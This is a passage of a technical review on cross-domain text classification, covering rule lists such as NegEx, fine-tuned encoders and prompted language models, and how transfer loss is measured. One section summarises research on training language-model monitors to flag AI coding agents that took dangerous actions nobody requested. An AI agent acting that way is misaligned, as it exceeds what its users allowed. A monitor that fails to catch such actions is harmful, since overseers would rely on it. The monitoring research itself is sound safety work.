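Before adaptation, NegEx performed far better than the encoder NegBERT. This isn't a fair test of encoders in general, because NegBERT was trained on reviews and tested on radiology reports, a much larger change than between two hospitals. After adaptation, NegBERT performed better than NegEx. Another encoder, ALBERT, reached 99.1% after training on the same reports.

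NegBio has more elaborate rules than NegEx but did much worse. Many of its errors occurred because symbols, as in "metastasis (−)", disrupted its grammatical analysis, or because it failed to find the medical term. Simple rules that need only a word list and a sentence may therefore keep their accuracy at a new hospital better than rules that depend on a parser.

Even after adaptation, NegEx still made 87 errors. In 21 of them it missed a trigger, for instance because a radiologist had typed "1.No evidence" without a space. The largest group, 37 errors, involved speculation. The hospitals wanted an alert for "acute infarct cannot be ruled out", but not when a scan had found no infarct and the radiologist suggested another scan to exclude one. NegEx treats all speculation alike and examines one sentence at a time, so it can't distinguish these cases.

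### Language models in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models can also be used without training on the target corpus. *Beyond Negation Detection* (Kocaman, Gul and colleagues, 2025) compared several systems on i2b2's "absent" label. NegEx had an F1 of 89.7%, and GPT-4o, prompted without fine-tuning, had 89.1%. BioBERT and a small version of Llama 3.1, both fine-tuned on i2b2, scored 97.2% and 97.5%.

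NegEx's score is probably too high, because it covers only the 1,978 of 2,594 negated terms that the program had recognised as medical terms. This may partly explain why the score is higher than Wu and colleagues' 82.1%. Kocaman and colleagues work for a company that sells medical language software, including some of the fine-tuned models.

Newer models have scored higher than the 92.1% of the edited NegEx rules, although on different test reports. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (Weng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused the 6,000 Taiwanese reports with revised labels. Given the hospitals' definition of negation and ten labelled reports, GPT-5.3 Chat had an F1 of 97.4%, Gemma 4 95.7% and Qwen3.6-Plus 95.0%. Encoders trained on 4,200 labelled reports scored 98.2% to 98.5%. Nobody has yet shown that the same prompt works at another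 hospital.

Some recent results are less favourable to language models. *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection* found that, in German emergency notes, a fine-tuned encoder handled negation well but a Mistral model prompted without examples did badly.

Rules can still score highly. *ClinicalBench* (2026) extends NegEx and ConText to 122 patterns and reports an F1 of 97.0% for negation in American hospital records. But the evaluation included only 51 terms labelled "absent" and about as many that the program had labelled "present", although "present" is far more common in the records. The sample therefore under-represented negated terms that the program wrongly labelled "present", so recall on ordinary records may be lower.

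*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information* compares rules, a prompted model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a fine-tuned model on notes from Japanese primary care. The task is broader than negation, and most of the notes concern COVID-19. On notes about other illnesses, macro-F1 was lower by 10 points for the rules (70.2% to 60.5%), 15 points for the prompted model (88.6% to 73.5%) and less than one point for the fine-tuned model (90.0% to 89.3%). There were only 31 such notes, so the differences are uncertain, but they provide no evidence that having no training corpus protects a system from losing accuracy when the subject changes.

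### Do the rules transfer better?

The fairest comparison in Wu and colleagues' results is between the rules and the classifier trained on the NegEx test set, because the rules and the training reports both come from one hospital in Pittsburgh. The two systems performed almost the same elsewhere. The rules scored less than four points higher on each of the other three corpora, and both systems did well or badly on the same ones.

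The choice of Pittsburgh doesn't seem to matter much. Averaged over the same three corpora, the rules scored 71.9%, classifiers trained on a single outside corpus 72.7%, and classifiers trained on all three outside corpora 77.3%. Unmodified rules therefore have no general advantage on this task when applied to a new corpus, even though "no" means the same thing in every hospital. Rules did better than trained systems when they had been written for very similar reports, as in Scotland, or when the trained system had learned from a completely different kind of text, as with NegBERT.

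The rules' errors are easier to correct than an encoder's. Someone who sees the false negations in the Dutch records can trace 18 of them to a missing "wel" and add it to the rules' word list without retraining anything. An encoder has no such list to edit, and the usual remedy is to label more texts. But editing the lists also requires some labelled texts from the new hospital, because a change that corrects known errors may cause new ones that would otherwise go unnoticed.

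## Language models given a written definition of the label

A zero-shot language model labels texts using a prompt that contains a question, the permitted answers and usually a short description of each. Piccolo and colleagues asked their models, in Italian, which main emotion a message expressed. They permitted the answers joy, sadness, anger and fear, and described fear only as "fear, anxiety, worry, apprehension, alarm".

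### From the instruction to a label

A chat model writes its answer as ordinary text, so a program has to check that the answer names exactly one of the labels. GPT-6 Luna, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, failed this check 9 times in 50,532 requests.

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In a method called label scoring, researchers compare the probabilities of the label names instead of having the model write an answer. Suppose that after the instruction and a message, "joy" has a probability of 0.30, "sadness" 0.06, "anger" 0.03 and "fear" 0.01, and all other words share the remaining 0.60. Dividing each label's probability by their sum, 0.40, gives 0.75, 0.15, 0.075 and 0.025, so the message is labeled "joy".

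Decision models return such probabilities directly. Strands Decider 2B, an open model, has an extra layer that turns its internal numbers into probabilities. The companies that sell the other two decision models in the study, Jev and OpenAI Decisions, haven't documented how those models produce their probabilities.

The choice of output method barely affects accuracy. The macro-F1 of Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, differed by at most one point between writing its answers and label scoring. OpenAI Decisions, which runs on GPT-6 Luna, scored the same as that model. Strands Decider 2B scored ten points higher than Qwen3.5-2B, which starts from the same base model, but Piccolo and colleagues attribute the difference to Strands Decider's extra training.

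Probabilities are still useful because a user can send uncertain texts to a person for review. This only works if labels given a probability of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. For the three decision models, probability and actual accuracy differed by 9 or 10 percentage points on average, compared with 20 to 23 points for encoders trained on another dataset. On an unfamiliar corpus, an encoder makes more errors and its probabilities overstate its accuracy.

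### How this differs from a word list

A rule-based program that used the five words that describe fear as its lexicon would find fear only in texts that contain one of them. A language model can also find fear in "my hands won't stop shaking and the doctor still hasn't called", because its training texts contained many descriptions of frightened people.

People write the definition in both cases. The five words are the rule-based program's entire rule, so anyone can work out how it will label any text. The language model's label also depends on billions of weights that nobody can read as rules.

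A written definition is harder to correct than a lexicon. Adding "dread" to a lexicon changes only the labels of texts that contain the word, while changing the description in a prompt might change many labels or none. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) cites two studies from the same year in which Jev and some open models sometimes followed an option's name instead of the definition attached to it. Someone who defines "hate speech" narrowly may therefore get labels that fit the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

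### Ten emotion datasets

Piccolo and colleagues compared zero-shot models with two encoders on 12,633 test texts in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. Both encoders had some earlier training on emotions: tabularisai on texts written by language models, and XLM-EMO on real emotion datasets. They left XLM-EMO out of two of the ten tests because it had already trained on that corpus. These are the average macro-F1 scores:

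| System | Ten datasets | Eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, zero-shot | 0.706 to 0.708 | 0.679 to 0.681 |
| tabularisai, trained on the same dataset | 0.717 | 0.694 |
| tabularisai, trained on another dataset | 0.553 | 0.536 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on the same dataset | | 0.690 |
| XLM-EMO, trained on another dataset | | 0.596 |
| XLM-EMO as published, with no further training | | 0.616 |

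The target drop is 16 points for tabularisai and 9 for XLM-EMO. The best zero-shot models avoid nearly all of that loss, coming within about one point, on average, of an encoder trained on the target. However, the test sets are too small to rule out a true average gap of four or five points.

The last two rows show that training on labelled texts from elsewhere can make a model worse. XLM-EMO did worse after further training on a different emotion dataset, perhaps because it lost some of what it had learned from its broader collection. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri, 2026) reports a similar effect on a different task, scoring answers from 1 to 5. Training on data from another domain could make the larger models worse. It helped the smaller ones, but they still did worse than large models without that training.

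The figures for "another dataset" average over all the possible sources, and a careful user might choose a better one. But even when Piccolo and colleagues picked the best source for each test set after seeing the results, Jev stayed 7.1 points ahead of tabularisai and 4.8 ahead of XLM-EMO. The best source was often the same corpus in another language, so sharing a platform and labelling instructions seems to matter more than sharing a language. For example, the best source for the German part of Universal Joy, a collection of Facebook posts, was the French part.

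### What to expect on an eleventh dataset

The averages hide large differences in both directions:

| Dataset | Training texts | Jev | tabularisai, same dataset | tabularisai, another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIGHTER (German) | 1,388 | 0.845 | 0.712 | 0.560 |
| EMit (Italian) | 1,432 | 0.765 | 0.809 | 0.611 |
| SemEval-2018 (English) | 4,257 | 0.798 | 0.797 | 0.632 |
| Universal Joy (French) | 3,800 | 0.502 | 0.583 | 0.417 |
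| GoEmotions (English) | 24,802 | 0.598 | 0.778 | 0.517 |

To estimate the difference on a new dataset, Piccolo and colleagues treated their ten as a sample from a larger population, in which each dataset has its own true difference between Jev and the in-domain encoder. The 95% prediction interval is

mean difference ± t · √(τ² + s²)

The mean difference is −0.011, so Jev scored lower on average. The standard deviation of the true differences, τ, is 0.085. The standard error of the mean, s, is about 0.028, calculated from the reported confidence interval, and t is 2.31 for ten datasets. These values give a range of −0.011 ± 0.206, or −0.22 to +0.20, for a new dataset. An encoder trained on that dataset could plausibly score anywhere from 22 points above Jev to 20 points below it.

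Testing more datasets would barely narrow this interval, because nearly all of its width comes from τ. With a hundred datasets and the same τ, the interval would still extend about 17 points either way. Someone with a new corpus therefore learns little from the average gap of one point and needs some labelled texts to find out which approach suits that corpus.

There are possible explanations for the two extremes, GoEmotions and BRIGHTER. On GoEmotions, Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 joyful texts "anger" and 169 "sadness", compared with 126 and 40 for the in-domain encoder. "Joy" in this version of the corpus combines many positive emotions that the original labellers marked separately, so it may not match the word's everyday meaning. But GoEmotions also has by far the most training texts, which could explain the encoder's lead just as well. The encoder may have done badly on BRIGHTER because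 that corpus has very few training texts, but EMit has hardly any more, and Jev has no significant advantage there.

### Replacing 24 published classifiers

Four broad emotions are easy labels to describe. Šuppa and Kopčan tested a much wider range of tasks. They took 24 papers published between 2024 and 2026, replaced each paper's classifier with Jev, and kept the original test texts, label definitions and scoring. They wrote each question from those definitions before running Jev on the test texts. They counted Jev as matching the published method if it scored higher or at most 0.5 points lower.

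Here are some of the results. The measure of accuracy differs between tasks, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Possible labels | Jev | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a research abstract | 53 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| Is a summary faithful to the story? | 2 | 77.4 | 65.7 |
| Is this advice safe? | 2 | 78.4 | 96.5 |
| A tweet's stance towards a subject | 3 | 60.7 | 81.2 |
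| Type of implicit hate speech | 6 | 41.9 | 60.0 |
| Relation between two named things | 352 | 54.1 | 89.1 |

Jev matched the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. These included all 8 where the published method had not been trained on the paper's labels, but only 4 of the 38 where it had. Part of this difference must arise because methods trained on the right labels are harder to beat. Jev did best on yes-or-no questions, where it matched the published method on five of six test sets. It matched none of the published methods on the five test sets with more than 300 possible labels.

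The overall rate of 12 in 46 doesn't apply to classification tasks in general. Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and picked 15 of the 24 because they expected them to be hard. The 38 trained methods had the advantage of training texts made for the same task, so these results don't show how well those methods would have done on a new corpus.

### Conventions that the label doesn't mention

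Jev fell short on 34 test sets, and Šuppa and Kopčan looked for the main cause in each case. They attributed 18 of the shortfalls to an annotation convention, a rule that the labellers followed but the label's name doesn't state. They attributed four to very large sets of labels and one to Jev's rounding of probabilities to two decimals. The other 11 had other or unclear causes. A language model drafted these judgements and one of the authors checked them, changing 7 of the 34, so the count of 18 is approximate.

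In the implicit hate speech corpus, "Incitement to Violence" includes posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the human labellers gave it to 150. The i2b2 medical corpus has a similar hidden rule that "afebrile" counts as a negated fever.

If a missing convention is the problem, stating it in the prompt should help. Šuppa and Kopčan tested this with versions of the questions that an automatic search had improved using labelled texts. They took 65 sentences that stated a convention from the improved questions and added them to the original ones. After both versions were adjusted to the label frequencies, the added sentences raised the average score by 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). The gain was more than nine points in two versions of the stance question.

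Removing the same sentences from the improved questions lowered the score by 1.3 points, which could be chance. The improved questions had gained 14.4 points, so explicit conventions account for only a small part of what better questions and some labelled texts can achieve. The 2.5-point gain also depended partly on labels, because the search found those sentences using labelled examples. A user who has only the label names might easily not think of them.

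Giving a model the labellers' guidelines isn't always enough. In one task, the model had to decide the order of two events in a news story. The original question included the guidelines, with a rule that labellers should answer "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a more specific answer. The model scored 54 with this question, and adjusting its answers to the label frequencies raised the score to 60. With a question that described each order in plain words and left out the 80% rule, and a small classifier fitted to the model's answers, the score was 62.

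### What 500 labels add

With labelled texts from the target corpus, there are several ways to improve on the prompt. Šuppa and Kopčan compared them on 13 scoring tasks by the share of the gap to the published method that each one closed. On the stance task, Jev scored 60.7 with the prompt alone and 77.0 with the improved questions, and the published method scored 81.2. The share closed is therefore 16.3 / 20.5, or 80%. These are the medians over the 13 tasks:

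| Method | Gap closed | Cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, adjusted to the label frequencies | 23% | $0.04 |
| Jev, with improved questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

To improve the questions, another language model rewrites them in many ways. Jev answers them all for 400 labelled texts, and a logistic regression learns to predict the labels from the answers. The search then keeps the questions that work best. The finished system is a trained classifier whose features are answers to questions that people can read.

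Every method except the first used more than 500 labels in total, because it also needed between 376 and 1,000 validation labels to choose among versions. Šuppa and Kopčan had also developed their search on eight of the 13 tasks, including the test texts. On the other five, which they selected by a fixed rule after finishing the search, the improved questions again closed a median of 72%. All of these gains are in-domain. A regression fitted to one corpus's labels could be wrong for the next corpus, as could the weights of any other trained classifier.

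### Training on one question and asking another

A language model can be fine-tuned to classify texts by more than one definition, because each training text can come with a written question. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested how well such training carries over to new questions and texts. They trained Qwen3 models to answer 1 or 0 and scored each text by the probability of 1 divided by the combined probability of 1 and 0.

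In one experiment, researchers trained a language model to judge whether a conversation contained a request for help with a cyberattack or similar harm. They then tested whether it could tell when an AI program, given a coding task, had done something dangerous that nobody had requested. The training gave 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on the kind of text used in the test. Training on film reviews helped less.

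Martin and Roger also mixed the two kinds of training text, each paired with its own question. Accuracy on the coding transcripts was still rising at 14 cyber-harm conversations per transcript. This is useful for someone who has few labelled texts from the target task but many from a related one.

But training on a single question can stop a model from following new ones. After training only on a question about cyber harm, a model also flagged requests about chemical harm and misinformation, which the question didn't cover. Martin and Roger call this "overflowing". They call a second failure "sticking". When they kept the same kind of conversation but asked whether the user was French, the model still answered "yes" to the harmful requests, though it had answered correctly before the training.

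Both failures resemble what happens when a model learns shortcuts from a training corpus. If every training example includes the same question, a model can label them all correctly without using the question. A word list can't fail this way, because replacing the list removes the old rule entirely.

Training on general instructions afterwards largely corrected both failures and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. In another test, training on 3,000 classification examples and then on 200,000 general instruction examples did not undo the benefit of the first step. Even without this general training, accuracy was the same when Martin and Roger paraphrased the question or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0.

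### Sentiment, topic and genre in South Slavic languages

Whether a prompt is enough also depends on the kind of label. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuned encoders with nine prompted language models on 14 test sets in English, Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. On average across the test sets, GPT-5 and GPT-4o ranked highest and the encoders came third.

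Most of the language models matched or beat the encoder on sentiment in parliamentary speeches, although the encoder had been trained on 13,000 labelled sentences. The encoders beat most of the language models at classifying topics, with 17 or 22 labels, and the genre of web pages. Sentiment labels need less explanation than genre labels, which depend on guidelines about where one genre ends and the next begins.

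The encoder's lead was clearest for genre in the South Slavic languages, but that result probably overstates its advantage. Those test sets had only 80 texts each, and their creators had removed the harder texts. The encoder's lead was smaller on the English genre texts, which were a random sample of web pages. The language models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

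### Price and speed

Prompted models have become cheap. Piccolo and colleagues estimate about $0.02 per thousand short posts for each of the three commercial services, and Šuppa and Kopčan paid a median of $0.05 per thousand texts for Jev. At these rates, labelling a million texts would cost about $20 to $50, much less than paying people to label a training set.

Speed varies more. These are the times per text, from tests on different computers and texts of different lengths:

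| System | Seconds per text |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder, parliamentary speeches | 0.02 |
| Strands Decider 2B, on a rented graphics processor | 0.07 |
| Jev and OpenAI Decisions, over the internet | 0.22 to 0.23 |
| Most language models in the South Slavic study | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, over the internet | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, parliamentary speeches | 5.5 |

By these figures, most of the prompted models in the South Slavic study took 30 to 70 times as long as the encoder, although Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues describe them as three to seven times slower. Classifying a million texts one at a time would take about six hours with the encoder, two and a half days with Jev and nearly two weeks with GPT-6 Luna. Sending many requests at once shortens these times.

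A word list should be faster than any of them because it only looks up each word in a table, though none of these studies timed one. It runs on an ordinary computer, so the texts stay on the user's own machine, which may matter more than speed for medical records. Open models such as Strands Decider 2B can also run on the user's machine if it has a suitable graphics processor.

For very large collections, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues suggest using a language model to label some of the texts and training an encoder on those labels to classify the rest. The training texts come from the target corpus, so there is no change of source between training and use. However, if the language model misapplies the label, the encoder will learn to do the same.

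### Rewording, repetition and checking

Users without labelled texts can't test which wording of a question works best, so the wording should matter as little as possible. Piccolo and colleagues used four versions of their question, each with the answers in a different order. For Jev, OpenAI Decisions and GPT-6 Luna, the standard deviation of macro-F1 across versions was about one point. Asking the question in the language of the texts instead of Italian changed their scores by less than one point.

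Small general models are much less reliable. The standard deviation for Qwen3.5-2B was 7.3 points, and on one Italian dataset its best and worst versions were 31 points apart. It picked the first answer in the list about a third of the time, rather than the expected quarter. Asking in the language of the texts raised its score by 6.2 points on the German, Spanish and French datasets.

Individual labels can change even when average quality stays the same. When Piccolo and colleagues repeated their requests to GPT-6 Luna and Jev about ten days later, overall quality was the same to within a point, but GPT-6 Luna gave a different answer 4.6% of the time and Jev 1.1%. Šuppa and Kopčan sent Jev identical requests twice, and 173 of 6,324 labels changed, nearly all of which Jev had given with low confidence. The companies can also replace a model without changing its name, whereas a word list gives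 the same label every time until someone edits it.

Word lists and prompted models differ most when someone asks why a particular text got its label. With a word list, the answer is a few words and their scores. A prompted model will give a reason if asked, but that reason is more generated text and may have little to do with how the model produced the label. An auditor can instead compare a sample of the model's labels with human ones and save every answer, as Šuppa and Kopčan did because new requests wouldn't reproduce their results exactly.

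## How the loss is measured, and what each choice costs

Andreevskaia and Bergler trained a support vector machine on film-review sentences. It classified 68.5% of film-review sentences correctly and 60.7% of product-review sentences, a loss of 7.8 points. But a machine trained on product-review sentences classified 76.9% of them correctly, and compared with that machine, the first one loses 16.2 points. Both figures are correct, and a study's conclusion can depend on which one it reports.

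### Source drop and target drop

Let SS be the in-domain score on the source corpus, TT the in-domain score on the target corpus, and ST the score of a classifier trained on the source and tested on the target. Then

source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

source drop − target drop = SS − TT

ST cancels out in the last line, so the gap between the two drops depends only on how well classifiers do on text from their own training corpus, not on how well they transfer.

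When a classifier trained on film sentences is tested on product sentences, the source drop is 7.8 points and the target drop is 16.2. In the other direction, the classifier trained on products gets 55.8% of film sentences right, a source drop of 21.1 points and a target drop of 12.7. Moving from products to films is therefore the worse transfer by source drop but the better one by target drop. The two drops differ by 8.4 points in both directions because classifiers trained and tested on the same kind of text score 8.4 points higher on products than on films.

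Source drop can also be a bad guide to which corpus to train on. These are the three machines from elsewhere tested on news sentences, where a machine trained on news gets 61.5%:

| Trained on | In-domain accuracy | Accuracy on news | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 68.5% | 55.2% | 13.3 | 6.3 |
| Blogs | 63.9% | 49.9% | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Products | 76.9% | 55.9% | 21.0 | 5.6 |

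The blog classifier does no better than chance on news, yet its source drop is seven points smaller than that of the product classifier, which scores highest on news. Target drop avoids this problem when classifiers are compared on a single target corpus. TT is then the same whatever the source, so the classifier with the highest score always has the smallest target drop.

Source drop is still the measure for a buyer who has read that a classifier is 76.9% accurate and wants to know how far below that its accuracy will fall. It also takes much less labelled data to measure. Target drop requires enough labelled target texts to train a second classifier, and anyone who has those would normally just use that classifier.

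If transfer is tested in both directions between every pair of corpora, the two drops have the same average, because each in-domain score enters both sums equally often. Both average 12.0 points over Andreevskaia and Bergler's twelve transfers. The choice between them therefore matters most in studies that test only a few transfers, or only transfers to hard corpora.

### How often is the target just harder?

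Calderon and colleagues' *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* reports both drops for 21 models across more than 14,000 shifts. The shifts cover seven tasks, each with five or six domains. Within a task, every domain had the same number of training texts, so each could be a source or a target. Some models were fine-tuned. The others were language models with a few worked examples in the prompt, and for these a shift meant the examples came from a different domain than the test text.

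The first column of numbers below gives the average drop for a large fine-tuned model. The other two give R², the share of variation in source drops that SS − TT accounts for.

| Task | Average drop | R², fine-tuned models | R², prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 3.0 | 34% | 94% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 1.5 | 83% | 80% |
| Finding opinions on single features, such as a laptop's screen | 23.9 | 27% | 99% |
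| Answering questions | 0.3 | 75% | 71% |
| Writing questions | 0.1 | 96% | 95% |
| Writing summaries | 1.0 | 95% | 75% |
| Writing titles | 1.3 | 92% | 82% |

In most of these tasks, a large source drop mainly indicates that the target domain is harder. But in the two tasks where fine-tuned models lost most, the difference in difficulty accounts for at most about a third of the variation, so those models had real trouble with unfamiliar domains.

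SS − TT is one of the two parts of the source drop, so a high R² shows only that the other part, the target drop, varies little. The target drops could still be large. If every target drop were exactly 10 points, R² would be 100% even though every transfer went badly. Calderon and colleagues make the same point.

For fine-tuned models, both the source drop and the target drop were positive in more than half of the shifts on most tasks, whereas a random ordering of SS, TT and ST would make both positive a third of the time. Less often, and in only about half of the tasks, the source drop was positive and the target drop negative, so the classifier trained on the source beat the one trained on the target. It was more common for the source drop to be negative and the target drop positive, a loss that a user wouldn't notice. For example, a classifier might score 70% on its own corpus and 80%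 on an easier one, where a classifier trained on the easier corpus would have scored 90%.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that researchers should report both drops, or the target drop if they can report only one. They also argue that the field has exaggerated the problem by measuring source drop on test sets built to be hard, such as HANS. That seems right for most of their tasks, but their average drops come from mild shifts. Five of the seven tasks divide a single collection by subject or genre. The other two, the sentiment and single-feature tasks, combine collections from different projects and have the largest losses. Differences in how the projects labelled their texts may partly explain this, though the single-feature task also had the fewest training texts.

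### Ratios instead of differences

A loss of five points means more when the in-domain error is 5% than when it is 30%. Glorot and colleagues therefore divided instead of subtracting. If e(S,T) is the error rate on target T after training on source S, and e_b(T,T) is the error rate of a plain support vector machine trained and tested on T, their transfer ratio is

Q = average of e(S,T) / e_b(T,T) over all pairs of different corpora

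A ratio of 1 means no loss, and 2 means twice as many errors. For Andreevskaia and Bergler's classifiers, the ratio is 39.3 / 23.1 = 1.70 going from films to products and 44.2 / 31.5 = 1.40 going from products to films.

The transfer ratio always uses the plain machine as its reference, so a method can get a good ratio just by being a better classifier in general. On the four-product benchmark, each product had one source from which Glorot and colleagues' method made fewer errors than the plain machine trained on the product itself. To separate general improvement from better transfer, they also reported an in-domain ratio, which compares the new method with the plain machine when both are trained and tested on the same product. On their larger collection, the new features improved transfer more than they improved in-domain results, so they helped with the change of product in particular.

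Neither ratios nor differences take account of guessing. The blog machine does no better than guessing on news, yet its target drop of 11.6 and its ratio of 50.1 / 38.5 = 1.30 are both better than the film machine's figures on products (16.2 and 1.70). The film machine has clearly learned something that works on products, since it keeps 10.7 of the 26.9 points by which the in-domain machine beats guessing, or 40%. On news, the blog machine keeps none of the in-domain machine's advantage over guessing.

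Glorot and colleagues' own error rates are also hard to compare across datasets without accounting for guessing. The plain machine's average transfer error was 24.3% on the benchmark and 14.5% on the larger collection of 22 kinds of product. Calling every review positive would be wrong 50% of the time on the benchmark, which has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and about 19% of the time on average across the kinds of product in the larger collection, where most reviews are positive. The plain machine therefore beat that rule by 26 points on the benchmark and by four or five on the larger collection.

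### Systems with no source corpus

A rule-based system has no SS to subtract from, but we can instead treat the texts its makers worked with as the source. By this measure, NegEx has a source drop of 13 to 33 points from the Pittsburgh reports to the other three medical corpora. This doesn't always work, because some systems have no obvious source corpus. Andreevskaia and Bergler, for example, built their lexicon from a dictionary database and lists of adjectives.

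Rules have no source drop, so people tend to judge them by how much their scores vary. Andreevskaia and Bergler call their lexicon's performance "bounded but stable", and its accuracy does stay between 57.5% and 63.3% on all four collections. Its gap to the classifier trained in-domain varies much more: the classifier is ahead by 11.0 points on films, 0.6 on blogs and 17.6 on products, and behind by 0.8 on news. The lexicon scores about the same even on products, where much better results were possible. Stable scores don't mean that a system is accurate, since a program that labelled every sentence positive would vary even less, scoring 50% on any balanced corpus.

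Those four differences are only loosely target drops, because they compare two kinds of system. A closer equivalent is the score of the same rules after someone revises them for the target corpus, minus their score before. For the Dutch version of ConText on GP notes, that difference was at least 13 points. Few papers report both scores, so for most rule-based systems nobody knows how much of a low score comes from the move to a new corpus and how much from the limits of the rules.

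Prompted language models can look robust for the same reason. These are F1 scores from Calderon and colleagues for their best fine-tuned model on each task and for GPT-4 with four examples in the prompt:

| Task | Fine-tuned, in-domain | Fine-tuned, cross-domain | GPT-4, same-domain examples | GPT-4, other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.5 | 91.7 | 95.2 | 94.7 |
| One sentence implies another | 91.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 | 86.0 |
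| Opinions on single features | 74.4 | 47.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Answering questions | 83.7 | 83.5 | 71.0 | 71.1 |

On single features, the fine-tuned model lost 27 points and GPT-4 lost only three, but GPT-4 had started much lower, and their final scores were less than a point apart. On the same task, GPT-4's worst source drop was 28.9 points and its worst target drop was 6.9. The two measures differ this much because some domains are far harder than others.

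Those results are from 2023, and a small drop no longer indicates a low score. Piccolo and colleagues tested zero-shot models in 2026, and the best came within about one point, on average, of encoders trained on the target dataset.

### Splitting a loss between texts and labels

Neither drop shows how much of a loss comes from the texts and how much from the labels. Relabelling some target texts under the source's instructions makes it possible to put a number on each cause:

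rise in error = (B − A) + (C − B)

Suppose a classifier's error rate is 10% on source texts, 30% on target texts, and 16% on the same target texts when they are labeled under the source's instructions. Then 6 points of the 20-point loss come from the change in texts and 14 from the change in labeling.

In practice almost nobody has B. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) proposed a way to do without it, using the kinds of text that occur in both corpora. Their method first estimates how likely each text is to come from either corpus, and uses this to give more weight to texts that could plausibly have come from both. It then splits the loss into three steps:

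1. from all source texts to the shared kinds of text, with source labels;
2. from source labels to target labels, on the shared kinds of text;
3. from the shared kinds of text to all target texts, with target labels.

Suppose a classifier's error rate is 10% on the source corpus and 30% on the target corpus. On texts shared by both, its error rate is 13% with source labels and 21% with target labels. Of the 20-point increase, 3 points reflect texts that are familiar but harder, 8 reflect a change in labels, and 9 reflect unfamiliar texts.

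The loss due to labels was 14 points when measured by relabelling but is only 8 by this method, because the method can't detect a change of labels among texts that never occur in the source. It counts the other 6 points in the third step. The method therefore works best when the two corpora overlap a lot, as two sets of tweets might. For film and hotel reviews, the third step could include most of the loss. The second step can also include the effect of different label frequencies.

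Both ways of splitting the loss also apply to rules, with the development corpus as the source. They would be especially useful for cases like "afebrile" in the medical records.

### Controlled shifts and realistic ones

Calderon and colleagues concentrated on changes of topic and gave all the domains in a task similar label frequencies and equal amounts of training text. This makes the cause of a loss easier to identify, but it also removes several problems that occur in practice.

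They also tested the effect of one of these restrictions, which fixed the share of questions with no answer in the text at 20% in each domain of the question-answering task. When they let this share vary between 5% and 40%, as it did in the original data, the average drop of the large RoBERTa encoder rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, because moves to easier domains offset moves to harder ones. Its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6 points, and that of a smaller RoBERTa rose from 5.0 to 24.4. The worst case is often more useful than the average to someone with a single target corpus, who has no other domains to offset a large drop.

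Controlled shifts tend to favour trained classifiers. If all the labels come from one website's star ratings, as most of Mansour and colleagues' did, what a classifier has learned about that scale stays valid. Using corpora from separate projects removes this advantage but doesn't necessarily help rules, as the medical results showed.

A test designed around one weakness favours systems that don't have it. For example, HANS would probably suit hand-written grammar rules, while a test of sarcastic reviews would put rules at a disadvantage.

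### Merging labels or dropping them

Two corpora rarely use the same labels, so researchers merge labels until the lists match or drop the texts that don't fit. Piccolo and colleagues did both to get four emotions. They merged the many positive emotions in GoEmotions into "joy" and dropped texts labelled with disgust, surprise or no emotion. They also dropped 5,237 texts that had more than one of the four emotions, which removed about 30% of one English corpus.

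Merging categories keeps more of the texts, but it creates a category that the original labellers never had in mind. An encoder can learn its odd boundaries from thousands of examples, while someone writing a word list or a prompt has to guess them, so merging tends to favour training on the target corpus.

Dropping texts with two emotions or none usually makes the test easier for every system, because those texts are hard to classify. Dropping neutral texts helps word lists in particular. A list that counts "good" in "a good deal of rain" as praise loses no accuracy on a test without neutral sentences. Real use includes those sentences, and a program that can only choose among four emotions will assign one to every neutral text, such as a bus timetable.

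Piccolo and colleagues dropped the label "love" from the Italian corpus EMit, though they could have merged it into "joy". Their prompt describes joy partly as "affection", so the zero-shot models would probably have labelled many of the "love" texts as "joy", and merging the labels would then have raised the models' scores.

### Choosing settings with source or target texts

Developers training an encoder must choose, for example, how fast to adjust the weights and when to stop. They usually do this by testing several versions on held-out source texts, as Glorot et al. and Calderon et al. did. This method requires no target labels, but developers can't tell from source texts which version will transfer.

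Calderon and colleagues found that average scores mostly settled after a few passes through the training texts, while the score on the worst target domain kept fluctuating. They also fine-tuned a RoBERTa encoder in two ways, once updating its word vectors and once keeping them fixed. Both versions had an in-domain F1 of 95.13 on sentiment, but the worst drop on a target domain was 19.2 points with updated vectors and 13.0 with fixed ones. Tests on source texts would have given no reason to prefer the fixed vectors.

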